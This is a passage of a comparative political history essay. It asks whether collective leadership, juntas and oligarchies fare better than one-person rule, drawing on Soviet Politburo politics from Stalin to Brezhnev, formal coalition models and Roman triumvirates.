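# Collective Leadership, Juntas and Oligarchies Compared with One-Person Rule

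## Rule by one person and rule by a small group: what is being compared

Most dictatorships have one leader whom the outside world knows by name, but that leader rarely governs alone. Generals, party secretaries, ministers or relatives hold part of the power, and in some countries they hold enough to overrule or replace the leader. Scholars of politics have long asked whether people fare better under such a group than under a single ruler whom nobody can check. A related question is why some ruling groups share power for decades while others come under the control of one member.

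The Soviet Union had both kinds of rule. Joseph Stalin held personal power from the 1930s until his death in 1953. Afterwards the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, recovered enough strength to depose his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. The Russian organisation Memorial counted arrests from the security services' reports. Zhemkova's *The scale of Soviet political terror* gives the totals as 936,750 in 1937 and 638,509 in 1938, against about 12,000 for all of 1959 to 1987. Some of these arrests were on non-political charges such as smuggling or counterfeiting, but Memorial puts their share at no less than 23 to 25 per cent across the Soviet period, which is far too little to account for the gap.

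Other years in the same series fit the contrast less well. Arrests fell to 44,731 in 1939, although Stalin's power was as unchecked as the year before, and stood at 17,747 in 1952, his last full year in power. A working Politburo did not prevent mass repression from 1930 to 1932, when the security police arrested more than 375,000 people every year and the state exiled over two million peasants as "kulaks", its word for the better-off.

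### Terms

Under personalist rule, one person decides policy and appointments, and no colleague or body can reliably overrule or remove that person. Under collective leadership, the members of a small ruling body share decisions and can overrule or remove whoever ranks first. An institutionalised autocracy is a non-democracy in which a party, officer corps, council or legislature limits the leader. Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI, is a standard example.

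Two further terms, oligarchy and junta, describe who rules but not how equal the rulers are. An oligarchy is rule by a closed minority, which may have a handful of members or, as in Venice, many hundreds. A junta is a ruling body of military officers, usually the heads of the armed services. After Turkey's 1980 coup, for example, the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie ruled through a National Security Council. The generals had voted on the coup beforehand, according to *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018). A junta can practise collective leadership, or it can continue in name even though one officer controls the others.

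Studies differ in how they use the term "personalist". *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a statistical study of growth under different kinds of autocracy, applies it to regimes that concentrate power in "an individual or small elite". On that wording, a junta of three officers who answer to nobody else could count as personalist, even if any two of them could overrule the third. The study therefore compares narrow rule with limited rule, which is close to comparing one ruler with several, but not the same.

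In practice there is no sharp line between these arrangements. Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, distinguishes a predominant dictator, who is clearly the strongest member of the leadership but generally works through it, from a dominant one, who ignores colleagues at will and is more powerful than all of them combined. A single regime can move back and forth between the two. Gill's *Collective Leadership in Soviet Politics* (2018) describes "pure oligarchy" from 1923 to 1929, Stalin moving from predominant to dominant leader between 1930 and 1953, and a predominant leader within a collective from 1964 to 1982.

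The number of people at the top is a poor guide to a regime's place on this scale. *The Politbiuro in the 1930s* records ten full members of the Politburo after the party congresses of 1930 and 1934 and nine after the congress of 1939, so its size barely changed. Yet Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, a study based on the Soviet archives, reports that its formal meetings fell from forty-seven in 1932 to twenty-four in 1933, nine in 1936 and two in 1939. Real power had passed to meetings in Stalin's Kremlin office, where he decided whom to see and officials reported to him personally.

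Zambia after independence is a milder example. The ruling party had an executive committee, but until 1967 its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, chose the members himself, and Geddes and colleagues conclude that a leadership group cannot limit a dictator who picks its members. Oman is the reverse case. It is a monarchy with one man on the throne, but in 1970 the ruling family, with British support, had the sultan's son oust his father for obstructing investment and development. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that even dictatorships without a party or a legislature often keep a politburo or ruling council of some kind. A council's ability to act against the person who chairs it matters far more than its existence.

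### Why rulers struggle to hold one another to a bargain

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) gives the most influential account of why such councils lose power. Dictators rarely control enough soldiers, officials and money to govern alone, so they share power with allies in return for support. Unlike parties to a contract, they and their allies cannot take a dispute to court, because a dictatorship has no independent authority that can enforce agreements among the people who run it. Any dispute between them could also turn violent.

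The leader has the motive and the means to take more than the agreed share, for example by using a post that controls appointments or procedure. In 1928 Stalin, as the party's General Secretary, outmanoeuvred his opponents in the Politburo by giving votes there to officials of the party's disciplinary body. No judge will reverse such a move, so the allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to replace the leader, which works only if they can detect a breach and punish it.

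Takeovers are hard to detect because so much happens in secret. The transfer of a regional commander may be routine, or it may be the start of a takeover. Allies who miss the signs lose power, and allies who see a plot where none exists may start a fight that destroys the regime. Formal institutions help allies avoid both errors. A committee that meets on fixed days, under known rules about membership and jurisdiction, regularly informs its members about what the leader is doing. If a meeting is cancelled or an appointment is irregular, all of them can see it at once.

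Punishment is harder, since rebels who fail can be killed. Suppose an ally values the present position at 100, and the leader's encroachment would cut it to 90. A revolt would preserve the 100 if it succeeded and leave the ally with nothing if it failed. Considering this dispute alone, the ally gains from revolt only if its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. Allies who foresee further encroachments should accept worse odds and resist earlier, but each would prefer that someone else took the risk. If they do not resist, the leader enters the next dispute with more resources, and their chances of success are lower. Svolik infers that a first among equals can become an invincible autocrat, though rarely, because the leader has to win several such contests.

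How well a group's rules constrain its leader therefore depends on the balance of force within the group. Svolik argues that institutions fail without a credible threat of force behind them. He cites China, where similar formal bodies constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, whose personal followings were far larger than any colleague's. Geddes and colleagues add a condition that applies especially to juntas. Officers can threaten a military ruler because many of them command armed men, but the ruler gains by consulting them only if they can also promise support in return. Senior officers in a factionalised army cannot promise this because they cannot stop their juniors from staging a coup of their own.

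Leaders do not always want to escape these limits. *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* argues that a dictator himself benefits from credible power-sharing, because it leaves him less exposed to conspiracies, coups and rebellions. Allies who trust that their share is safe have less reason to plot. But a dictator's promise to share power reassures them only while they could act against him if he broke it.

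### Contested and established autocracy

Svolik uses this reasoning to distinguish two forms of dictatorship, which he first set out in the article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still check the leader, though imperfectly, by threatening to rebel. In an established autocracy, the leader has gathered so much power that the allies can no longer credibly threaten removal. Personalist rule, as defined above, corresponds to the established form, and the slide into personal rule is the change from contested to established autocracy.

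Authoritarian leaders in general face a real threat from regime insiders. Svolik identified every authoritarian leader who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could determine how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The rest were assassinated or removed by foreign intervention. These figures are shares of falls, so they reveal little about a leader's risk in any given year, and they exclude leaders who died in office. Established autocrats, however, tend to leave in ways that have little to do with their inner circle. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

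Gill objects that this picture makes the leader's colleagues too uniform and too helpless. They usually head a ministry, the army or the security service as well as sitting on the ruling council. Such a post gives them expertise, a constituency to defend and some freedom from supervision, and the dictator needs them to do the job. In *Collective Leadership in Soviet Politics* he adds that the "allies" of Svolik's model are not one bloc. Some back the leader on everything, others only on some questions, and they quarrel over policy as well as power. This useful correction means that a leader can survive by keeping enough colleagues on side, and may gain from their quarrels by standing above them. But colleagues who run their ministries with little interference may still be unable to depose the leader. Stalin's colleagues had influence only as long as he allowed it. Rees finds that he delegated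 considerable powers to them up to 1936, and that even the strongest of them tried to anticipate his wishes.

The line between the two forms is also hard to observe. A leader who fears removal will avoid provoking it, so a threat that works may never be carried out. Rees reports that the Politburo never checked or thwarted Stalin, but its records contain no votes because members decided by consensus. A strong committee could leave similar minutes if its leader took care not to cross it. Few dictatorships have left correspondence as good as Stalin's, which helps settle his case. It shows that his two closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, sought his opinion on matters large and small and did not contradict him.

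### Which outcomes to compare

Whether rule by one person or by a small group is better depends on the outcome being compared. Economic growth is one such outcome, though Blattman and colleagues point out that scholars of personalist rule have studied it less than repression, conflict and regime collapse. The variability of growth matters as much as its average. Geddes and colleagues observe that both the fastest-growing and the most mismanaged countries in the world are dictatorships. A ruler whom nobody can overrule might produce more of both extremes.

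Repression and mass killing need to be compared separately from growth, because a government can manage an economy competently while it murders its opponents. On war, Blattman and colleagues summarise the theoretical argument that unconstrained rulers are more prone to fight because they bear fewer of the losses and may keep more of the gains. The comparison also covers how governments correct bad decisions. Subordinates who fear reprisals tell a ruler what he wants to hear, and a ruler who decides alone may have no colleague with the standing to disagree. Colleagues with their own power bases might speak up sooner, but they might also block one another or protect a shared mistake.

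The last outcome is whether the arrangement itself survives. This matters because any advantage of shared rule disappears once power is no longer shared, though durability is no merit in a government that abuses its people.

### Obstacles to inference

Whether a group or one person rules depends partly on conditions that existed before the regime took power. Geddes and colleagues argue that the organisation that seizes power carries its habits into government. A disciplined officer corps with an established hierarchy, such as Turkey's in 1980, can rule through a council and later organise its own withdrawal. A divided army is more likely to leave one man ruling without effective checks. If the country ruled by a council then fares better, council rule may be the reason, or the country may have had sounder institutions from the start.

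Comparing a country with itself at different dates holds its permanent features constant, but its circumstances still change, and sometimes they change the form of rule. Rees notes that the sharp decline of the Soviet party's central bodies in 1933 coincided with famine and with threats from Japan and Germany. Some of the disasters that historians associate with one-man rule may have helped to bring it about. Statistical studies face a similar problem, because economic trouble can both precede a change of regime and depress growth after it. Blattman and colleagues therefore adjust for income in the preceding years, but still urge caution about causal claims from such data.

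Regimes are also hard to classify when a ruling group slides into personal rule, because the same regime can then count as either type. In the case of Mao's China, Svolik, following historians of China, places the change around 1958, after which Mao overrode the interests he had earlier listened to. Gill holds that Mao did not exercise overwhelming power until 1966. The Great Leap Forward, the forced industrialisation and collectivisation drive that began in 1958 and led to millions of deaths, therefore falls under personal rule by Svolik's date but before it by Gill's. Statistical measures of personalism also classify Mao's years in power inconsistently.

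Even when the date of a slide from group rule into personal rule is clear, there are two defensible ways to count the years. One can assign each year to the form of rule in force at the time, or assign all of a regime's years to the form in which it began. Suppose that a yearly index of harm averages 10 while a ruling group stays collegial and 100 under personal rule, and that a quarter of the years in regimes founded by groups come after such a slide. Shared rule then scores 10 under the first method and 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100, or 32.5, under the second. The lower figure describes collective leadership while it lasts, but the higher one is closer to what people should expect when a group takes power and nobody yet knows whether its members will keep sharing it.

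## The Soviet Politburo, 1953–1982: how Khrushchev was removed and what followed

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without a designated successor, and the men around him announced that they would lead the country together. Over the next eleven years they had one colleague shot and demoted another, failed to depose Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, and deposed him in 1964. The group that replaced him ruled until Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, and its membership changed slowly. The two attempts to remove Khrushchev are especially useful to compare because they involved the same target and the same main party bodies but had different results.

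### Who elected whom

The Politburo, called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, decided policy. In June 1957 it had eleven full members, who could vote, and several candidate members, who could only speak. The Secretariat ran the party's administration, and its head, the First Secretary, had the most say in who received party posts across the country. The Central Committee was a larger body of regional party secretaries, ministers and generals, with 175 full members by 1964. Formally, a party congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the Presidium and the Secretariat and could overrule both.

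In practice the Central Committee usually approved what the Presidium had already decided. According to Mark Kramer's guide to its declassified records, published by the Cold War International History Project, the Committee met six times in the last twelve years of Stalin's life, for ten days in all. Some draft resolutions, written days before a plenum (a full meeting of the Committee), already stated that the members had adopted them unanimously.

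The historian Robert Daniels called the mechanism behind this the "circular flow of power". The party leader appointed the regional secretaries, who controlled the choice of delegates to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the leader in office. Committee members therefore had a personal interest in backing the man who could dismiss them. Stalin had used this system in the 1920s, first alongside Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev and then against them. Khrushchev, who became First Secretary in September 1953, had replaced 45 of the 84 leading republican and provincial secretaries by February 1956.

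### Beria's arrest and Malenkov's demotion

In March 1953 few people expected Khrushchev to succeed Stalin. Georgy Malenkov, the premier, ranked first. Lavrentiy Beria ranked second and ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which controlled the political police and their archives and had its own troops.

Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, uses archives and memoirs to reconstruct what happened after Stalin's death. Beria courted his colleagues by freeing the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and clearing the name of another colleague's dead brother. He also forbade torture and proposed reforms that most of the leadership supported. The others still removed him because they feared the compromising files he might hold on them. Khrushchev later wrote that the Presidium could not simply vote Beria out, since his guards could have arrested everyone in the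 room.

On 26 June 1953 the plotters against Beria had a group of senior officers wait next door while the Presidium met. On a signal from Malenkov, the officers came in and seized him. Some members had apparently not expected an arrest, and the draft of Malenkov's speech proposed only to move Beria to the oil industry. Tank divisions took up positions in Moscow. The party's rules required a two-thirds vote to expel someone from the Central Committee and gave the accused a right to attend, but the plotters kept Beria in a military bunker while the Committee condemned him. That December a special court sentenced him to death. Only two of its eight members had any connection with the justice system.

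The group had used force to stop Beria, who might have come to dominate it. None of the remaining leaders wanted a colleague to have his power over the police again, so they cut the police ministry's staff and in 1954 put state security under a new body, the KGB, which the party supervised more closely.

Malenkov's fall was gentler. He had promised more consumer goods and lower taxes on farming, and by most accounts he chaired meetings courteously and let others speak. Khrushchev forced him out of the premiership in February 1955, ostensibly for neglecting heavy industry. The CIA analyst Avis Bohlen (1962), in *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"*, pointed out that Anastas Mikoyan, who also favoured consumer goods, kept his post, which suggests that the policy dispute was largely a pretext. Malenkov stayed on the Presidium as a deputy premier, and Molotov later regretted helping to bring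 him down.

### June 1957: the majority that lost

By 1957 most of the Presidium had lost patience with Khrushchev. He announced decisions before his colleagues had agreed to them, and in May he criticised Molotov at a gathering of writers and artists, many of whom were not even party members. On 18 June his opponents used a Presidium meeting to demand his removal as First Secretary. Of the ten other full members, only Mikoyan, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko backed him. The other seven, including Malenkov, Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, opposed him.

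The charges against Khrushchev concerned how he ruled more than his policies. Malenkov said that the party had already had one tragic experience of one person holding too much power. The group wanted members to take turns chairing meetings. This was a modest reform, but Khrushchev soon labelled them an "Anti-Party Group" and accused them of wanting to bring back Stalin's methods. Molotov and Kaganovich had signed death warrants in the 1930s, but so had Khrushchev in Ukraine, as Kaganovich reminded him.

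A majority of the Presidium had decided against Khrushchev, but he survived by moving the decision to the Central Committee. Mikoyan explained in his memoirs that the Central Committee would have approved if told that the Presidium had removed Khrushchev, so it had to hear that the Presidium was divided. Khrushchev's supporters therefore needed time. Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, gained them some by demanding that Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich first answer for their part in Stalin's killings. He also declared that the army would not support any removals from the leadership. Meanwhile, military aircraft flew Central Committee members to Moscow.

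Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, and Marshal Ivan Konev headed a delegation of these members that demanded entry to the Presidium's meeting. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven, said that officers had come today and tanks would come tomorrow. The Presidium gave in, and the plenum opened on 22 June. Zhukov read out documents linking Molotov and Kaganovich to 38,679 executions, and members of the audience shouted down the accused.

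Participants disagreed about who saved Khrushchev. The Presidium kept no minutes from 18 to 21 June, and Khrushchev, Zhukov and Mikoyan each later gave himself the main role. *'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) argues for Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership. Khrushchev's opponents had arranged for Zhukov to be away on army duties that day, so someone had to fetch him. Western press reports within months, and a later CIA analysis, credited Furtseva with calling in supporters. In all these versions, the outcome depended on telephone calls and aircraft in the first few days.

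Scholars also disagree about how safe the plenum was for Khrushchev. Kramer believes Khrushchev knew the Central Committee would take his side. David Wolff, introducing the same collection of documents, thinks the result was uncertain before the session opened. An undated CIA memorandum, *The Khrushchev Purge*, described the Committee as packed with Khrushchev's people and noted that regional officials gained from his plan to move industrial management out of Moscow. The circular flow surely helped him. But the Committee also included Moscow ministers who stood to lose their posts under that plan, and Kirichenko told the plenum that Khrushchev's opponents had counted on them.

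The losers kept their lives. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov the director of a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich the manager of a potash works in the Urals. In October Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, whose help had made him dangerous, and in March 1958 he replaced Bulganin as premier. The appeal from eleven people to well over a hundred had freed Khrushchev from the colleagues best placed to restrain him, because a larger electorate does not limit a ruler who has chosen its members.

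### October 1964: the plenum ready in advance

Seven years later the plotters made sure Khrushchev had nobody left to appeal to. Brezhnev, by then the second man in the party, and Nikolai Podgorny, another party secretary, spent months sounding out Central Committee members. Khrushchev heard a warning of the plot through his son but left for a holiday by the Black Sea anyway. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned him there to call him back for a Presidium meeting.

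The meeting began on 13 October, and almost every speaker attacked Khrushchev. The Central Committee had rescued him in 1957, but this time its members were already assembling in Moscow at the plotters' invitation and would side with them. He gave in the next day. That evening Suslov read the plenum a list of Khrushchev's failings, and the members voted without debate to accept his "request" to retire on grounds of age and health.

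The army mattered less than it had in 1957, and the KGB mattered more. The plotters told the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, only shortly beforehand and needed only his consent. The KGB chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, was in the plot, and without him Khrushchev would probably have learned enough to act. *The Soviet Political Scene*, a CIA memorandum of 31 December 1964, reported that the KGB seemed to have helped chiefly by doing nothing unusual until the last moment. On 14 October, before the Central Committee convened, Semichastny replaced the agents who normally guarded Khrushchev's offices.

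Foreign Communists heard several versions of the charges. Among those the CIA found most plausible was one that Boris Ponomarev, a party secretary, gave to an Austrian delegation:

- Khrushchev had turned the quarrel with China into an exchange of personal abuse with Mao.
- After ten years of his agricultural policy, the country had needed record grain imports in 1963.
- He favoured relatives, encouraged a cult of himself and ignored his colleagues. He had given Egypt's President Nasser the country's highest award after the Presidium voted against it.

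Most of these complaints were old, so they do not fully explain the timing. The CIA pointed to a plenum on agriculture planned for November, at which Khrushchev might also have changed senior personnel. The rise of his son-in-law, the newspaper editor Aleksei Adzhubei, alarmed several members. Torigian suggests a similar motive in a separate article, *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (2022), arguing that Khrushchev was still extremely powerful and that his deputies struck because they feared he was about to replace them.

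Khrushchev received a pension, a flat and a country house, was watched by KGB minders, and lived until 1971. On the night he was removed, he reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire, and that this change was his contribution.

### What removed him?

One reading of these events is that party institutions had begun to check the leader. Within months of the 1957 crisis, Charles Bohlen, a former American ambassador to Moscow, wrote that collective leadership was "a reality and not a fiction" and saw no sign that police or soldiers had decided anything. The case looks stronger after 1964, when the Presidium voted to remove Khrushchev, the larger Central Committee ratified the vote, and he went into retirement.

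Torigian considers Bohlen almost completely wrong about 1957. He contrasts two models. In the first, contenders offer policies and favours to a defined group of electors, the best offer wins, and the army and police carry out the result. In the second, rules are ambiguous and no neutral party enforces them, so contenders win through personal prestige, damaging information, control over which body gets to decide, and the support of armed organisations. Under the first model, Beria and Malenkov, who both courted their colleagues, should have done better than Khrushchev, who insulted his. Torigian accepts that rules still mattered, since contenders tried to look lawful and losers accepted defeat rather than split the party. He calls the contest a "knife fight with weird rules". He interprets the struggles after Mao's death in much the same way.

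Shih (2023), reviewing the book, agrees that the armed organisations were important but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. Rules can gain force because people keep following them, even without an outside enforcer. Only a handful of top party figures ever competed for the leadership, and generals who commanded huge forces, including Zhukov, never tried to take it. Torigian's definition requires both clear rules and an impartial enforcer, which would make institutions weak in almost any dictatorship if, as Svolik assumes, dictatorships lack such an enforcer.

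The two crises support Torigian's claim that a majority of the Presidium was not enough to remove the leader. A majority tried and failed in 1957, when the defence minister and the KGB chief opposed it, and succeeded in 1964, when the KGB chief had joined it. But force alone cannot explain why the 1964 plotters assembled the Central Committee, whose vote showed every official in the country whom to obey, or why Khrushchev did not try to rally anyone once the Committee was against him.

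The second crisis also shows a limit of the circular flow. A leader's appointees have reason to be loyal while he protects their jobs, but Khrushchev had become the main threat to those jobs. The Central Committee that removed him had been chosen at his own congress in 1961. He had since split the regional party organisations into industrial and agricultural halves, which cut the power of the secretaries he had promoted. New party rules also required regular turnover in their posts.

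### Brezhnev's Politburo

The plenum of October 1964 resolved that one person should not again be both First Secretary and premier. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Aleksei Kosygin became premier. The CIA's analysts saw no reason to expect these leaders to do better at collective rule than their predecessors, and wondered who would answer the emergency line to Washington. They also thought that a sufficiently strong First Secretary could overturn the ban on holding both posts.

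Their pessimism proved mistaken, as no open struggle on the scale of 1957 followed and Brezhnev never became premier. The rule kept the offices of party leader and premier separate, but Brezhnev did not need the premiership to become more powerful than Kosygin. By the early 1970s he, not Kosygin, was holding summits with American presidents.

The new leaders restored the security that Khrushchev had taken from officials. They reunited the regional party organisations within weeks and dropped the turnover rules in 1966. About half the members of the Central Committee had lost their seats at the congress of 1961, whereas the congress of 1976 re-elected more than four-fifths. Security of tenure removed the most common motive for a plot, but also left ministers and secretaries in place whatever their results. The average age of the Politburo's full members rose from under sixty in the mid-1960s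 to about seventy by 1981.

Policy discussion did become livelier at first. *After Khrushchev* (Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov, 2022) uses the working notes of Presidium meetings from October 1964 to June 1965 to show vigorous debate, first about agriculture and, from spring 1965, about industrial planning. This debate led to Kosygin's reform of September 1965, which put more weight on sales and profits in judging factories and let managers keep part of the profit for bonuses and investment.

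The same reform restored the central industrial ministries, which Khrushchev had abolished. The ministries still allocated supplies, and planners still set most prices and targets, so managers who made more profit often had nothing useful to spend it on. The ministries also took back much of the discretion managers had been promised. After the Prague Spring of 1968, when economic reform in Czechoslovakia had led to political reform, many officials considered economic reform dangerous, and by the early 1970s little of it remained. Khrushchev had forced through reorganisations that his colleagues thought foolish, and they had been right about several. Under Brezhnev bad schemes were less likely to be adopted, but useful ones could fail because nobody would override the officials they threatened. By Western estimates, annual growth slowed from about 5 per cent in the late 1960s to about 2 per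 cent in the late 1970s. Collective rule cannot explain all of that slowdown, since other centrally planned economies slowed too.

The quarrel with China and the shortage of grain, which the charges of 1964 blamed on Khrushchev's personal failings, continued after his removal. Permyakov and colleagues confirm that the new leaders tried to mend relations with Beijing, yet Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border by 1969. Grain imports in the 1970s far exceeded those of 1963. The new leaders had corrected Khrushchev's style of rule and the reorganisations he had imposed on the party, but these two problems had causes beyond his personal failings.

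Brezhnev gained power gradually. Podgorny moved to the largely ceremonial post of head of state in 1965. In 1967 Aleksandr Shelepin, an ambitious former KGB chief, lost his place in the Secretariat, and Yuri Andropov replaced Shelepin's ally Semichastny at the KGB. Brezhnev's associates filled many of the vacancies. In 1977 Brezhnev had the Politburo drop Podgorny and became head of state himself. Because each move threatened only one or two people, the rest had little reason to unite against him.

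Brezhnev never acquired Stalin's power, and perhaps never sought it. He consulted the Politburo, and foreign officials noticed that he would not answer an unexpected proposal until he had discussed it there. This fits Gill's description of a predominant leader within a collective. But after 1964 nobody tested whether the others could still remove him. From the mid-1970s he was so ill that he could work for only a few hours a day, yet his colleagues kept him in office until he died, because any successor might have disturbed an arrangement that suited them all. Their ability to replace a leader did little for the country because they did not want to use it.

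### The decision on Afghanistan

The Politburo considered sending troops to Afghanistan twice in 1979 and reached opposite decisions. In March, after an uprising in the city of Herat, the country's communist government asked for Soviet soldiers. The Politburo discussed the request over several days and refused it. Kosygin, Andropov and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued against sending troops because they would end up fighting the Afghan population and would wreck relations with the West.

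By December 1979 Hafizullah Amin had overthrown the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and had him killed, weeks after Brezhnev received Taraki in Moscow. The KGB suspected Amin of turning towards the United States. On 8 December Brezhnev met Andropov, Gromyko, Suslov and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, in his office. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, objected to an invasion, but Ustinov overrode him. On 12 December a Politburo meeting approved the plan in a short handwritten note that referred to Afghanistan only as "A". Kosygin was absent and did not sign it. Several members who lived outside Moscow signed later.

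Soviet troops entered Afghanistan on 25 December 1979 and stayed for more than nine years. About 15,000 of them died, and common estimates of Afghan deaths are around a million.

No one man made this decision. Brezhnev was frail, and the pressure came mainly from Andropov and Ustinov. The whole leadership did not weigh the question as it had in March. The heads of the army, the police and the foreign ministry had agreed among themselves, and colleagues responsible for agriculture or industry had neither the information nor much incentive to challenge them. Such deference is natural when each member leaves the others' departments alone. Circumstances had also changed since March, so a full debate might still have ended in war, but it would have put Ogarkov's objections and the group's own earlier reasoning before everyone who had to sign.

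### Killing and imprisonment before and after 1953

Stalin's successors were far less repressive than he had been. The security police recorded 681,692 death sentences in political cases in 1937 and 1938 alone. After executing Beria and a number of his police associates, the new leadership executed none of its fallen rivals. Camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million prisoners when Stalin died and fewer than 600,000 by 1960. By Memorial's count, arrests stayed low through Khrushchev's last years in power and all of Brezhnev's.

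This fall is hard to credit to a settled system of collective rule, because it began before Stalin's heirs had worked out how to share power. An amnesty on 27 March 1953, three weeks after his death, freed about 1.2 million people, most of them serving short sentences for ordinary crimes. Beria banned torture on 4 April. Nobody yet knew who would lead, and Beria, who had a murderous past to live down, was using reform to win support. Rivalry among the heirs thus helped to empty the camps.

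Stalin's heirs disagreed about how much to say in public about his crimes, but Torigian finds that they were united in wanting no more mass purges. Stalin had imprisoned Molotov's wife, and Molotov believed that he himself would have been next. Sharing power helped the heirs prevent new purges, because a member who rebuilt an independent political police would have alarmed all the others, as Beria did.

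Collective rule can explain at most part of the decline in terror. Political arrests and executions had already fallen far under Stalin, with executions down to about 1,600 in 1952, although the camps were then close to their fullest. Mass terror also did not return after Khrushchev defeated his rivals in 1957, even though, according to Torigian, collective leadership had by then failed. The collective leadership could be harsh too. In December 1956, after the Hungarian uprising, the Presidium approved a letter demanding action against "anti-Soviet" elements, and political convictions rose the following year. In 1962, when Khrushchev was dominant, troops killed more than twenty protesters in Novocherkassk during a strike over food prices.

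The lasting change was the end of the leader's personal control over the police. Stalin's heirs dismantled it together because each feared being its next victim. Khrushchev dominated his colleagues for seven years without regaining that control, and the KGB sided with them when they turned on him.

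## Ruling groups of two or three: Rome, Moscow in the 1920s and Sudan

In a ruling body of eleven, like the Presidium of 1957, a faction can lose a supporter or two and still have a majority. Smaller groups lack this margin. In a trio, any two members can combine against the third, and in a pair, the weaker member has no other member to ally with. Two trios in ancient Rome, one in Moscow in the 1920s and a pair of generals in Sudan all ended in one member's victory or in war. However, an economic model gives reasons to expect that some trios can last.

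### When three rivals can live together

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, sets out the model, which was published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which could be soldiers, money or followers. Members who together hold more than half the total can expel the rest for good. No promise binds the winners afterwards, so they may split again. Everyone looks ahead, wants above all to stay in the ruling group, and would rather share power with weaker colleagues than with stronger ones.

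Suppose that three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has a majority of the 12 units alone, but any two do. If the two weaker members expel the strongest, the one with 4 then holds a majority of the remaining 7 units and can expel the one with 3. The weaker partner in any pair faces the same danger and so refuses to join, and all three stay even if they don't trust each other. If the strongest member's power grows from 5 to 8, that member outweighs the other two combined and rules alone.

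A very strong member can also be the one the others expel. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins the original three, he cannot defeat their combined power of 12. But if they let him remove any one of them, he would outweigh the other two. The three therefore expel him, since they form a stable group without him. Beria's colleagues faced a similar danger in 1953.

When the members are nearly equal, the number of members decides the outcome:

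| Members | Who can expel the others | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The slightly stronger one | 1 |
| 3 | Any two, but the pair would not last, so nobody joins | 3 |
| 4 | Any three | 3 |
| 5 | Any three | 3 |
| 6 | Three members who together hold just over half | 3 |
| 7 | Only groups of four, five or six, which would not last | 7 |

A group is safe when the largest lasting group inside it makes up just under half of its members. The next safe size after seven is therefore fifteen, and in general the safe sizes are 2ⁿ − 1.

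Acemoglu and colleagues inferred that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. This result depends on the members having slightly unequal power. If two rulers had exactly equal power, neither could expel the other and the pair would last. Three exact equals would then be unsafe, because any two could expel the third and rule as a lasting pair. Exact equality is rare, but rivals who cannot tell which of them is stronger may behave as if they were equal.

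A different kind of model gives some support for the number three. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which voting rules would survive a vote on their own replacement. Under one set of assumptions, majority rule among three people survives, as does dictatorship. The result assumes that people obey the outcome of a vote, which armed rivals may not do.

### Pompey, Crassus and Caesar

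By 60 BC the Roman Senate had frustrated three ambitious men. Pompey, the Republic's leading general, wanted land for his veterans and approval of the settlements he had made in the east. Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, wanted relief for tax contractors who had overbid for their contracts. Julius Caesar, the weakest of the three, wanted a successful year as consul, the highest annual office, followed by a profitable military command. They formed a secret alliance, which later writers named the First Triumvirate. The Senate and elections continued throughout, and the alliance was never a government in its own right.

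As consul in 59 BC, Caesar could put laws directly to the popular assemblies. Pompey brought his veterans and reputation to their alliance, and Crassus brought money and followers. Each got what he wanted, including command in Gaul for Caesar. Pompey and Crassus were old rivals, so Caesar also served as the link between them, and Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia. The three renewed their bargain in 56 BC. Pompey and Crassus then used force and intimidation to become consuls again, took commands in Spain and Syria, and had Caesar's command extended by five years.

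Julia died in 54 BC. A year later Crassus died while invading Parthia, the empire east of Syria. This left two rulers, an arrangement that is unstable in the model, but Pompey and Caesar remained on friendly terms for a few years. The conquest of Gaul had given Caesar great wealth and an experienced army. Pompey moved towards Caesar's enemies in the Senate, who wanted Caesar to give up his command. In January 49 BC Caesar invaded Italy instead. He defeated Pompey the next year, and Pompey fled to Egypt, where the king's men murdered him. Caesar ruled as dictator until a group of senators killed him in March 44 BC.

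Crassus's death, which left Caesar and Pompey without a third partner, only partly explains the war between them. Caesar had also grown stronger, and Pompey could turn to the Senate as an ally outside the group.

### Antony, Octavian and Lepidus

The second Roman trio had far more formal power. Mark Antony had been Caesar's fellow consul and was an experienced general. Octavian, Caesar's adopted heir, was only eighteen when Caesar died, but the name he inherited attracted Caesar's veterans. Marcus Lepidus governed southern Gaul and part of Spain and had a large army. Octavian had fought Antony on the Senate's behalf in April 43 BC. By autumn the soldiers were urging the two men to make peace, and two of Caesar's assassins, Brutus and Cassius, were gathering an army in the east that threatened both.

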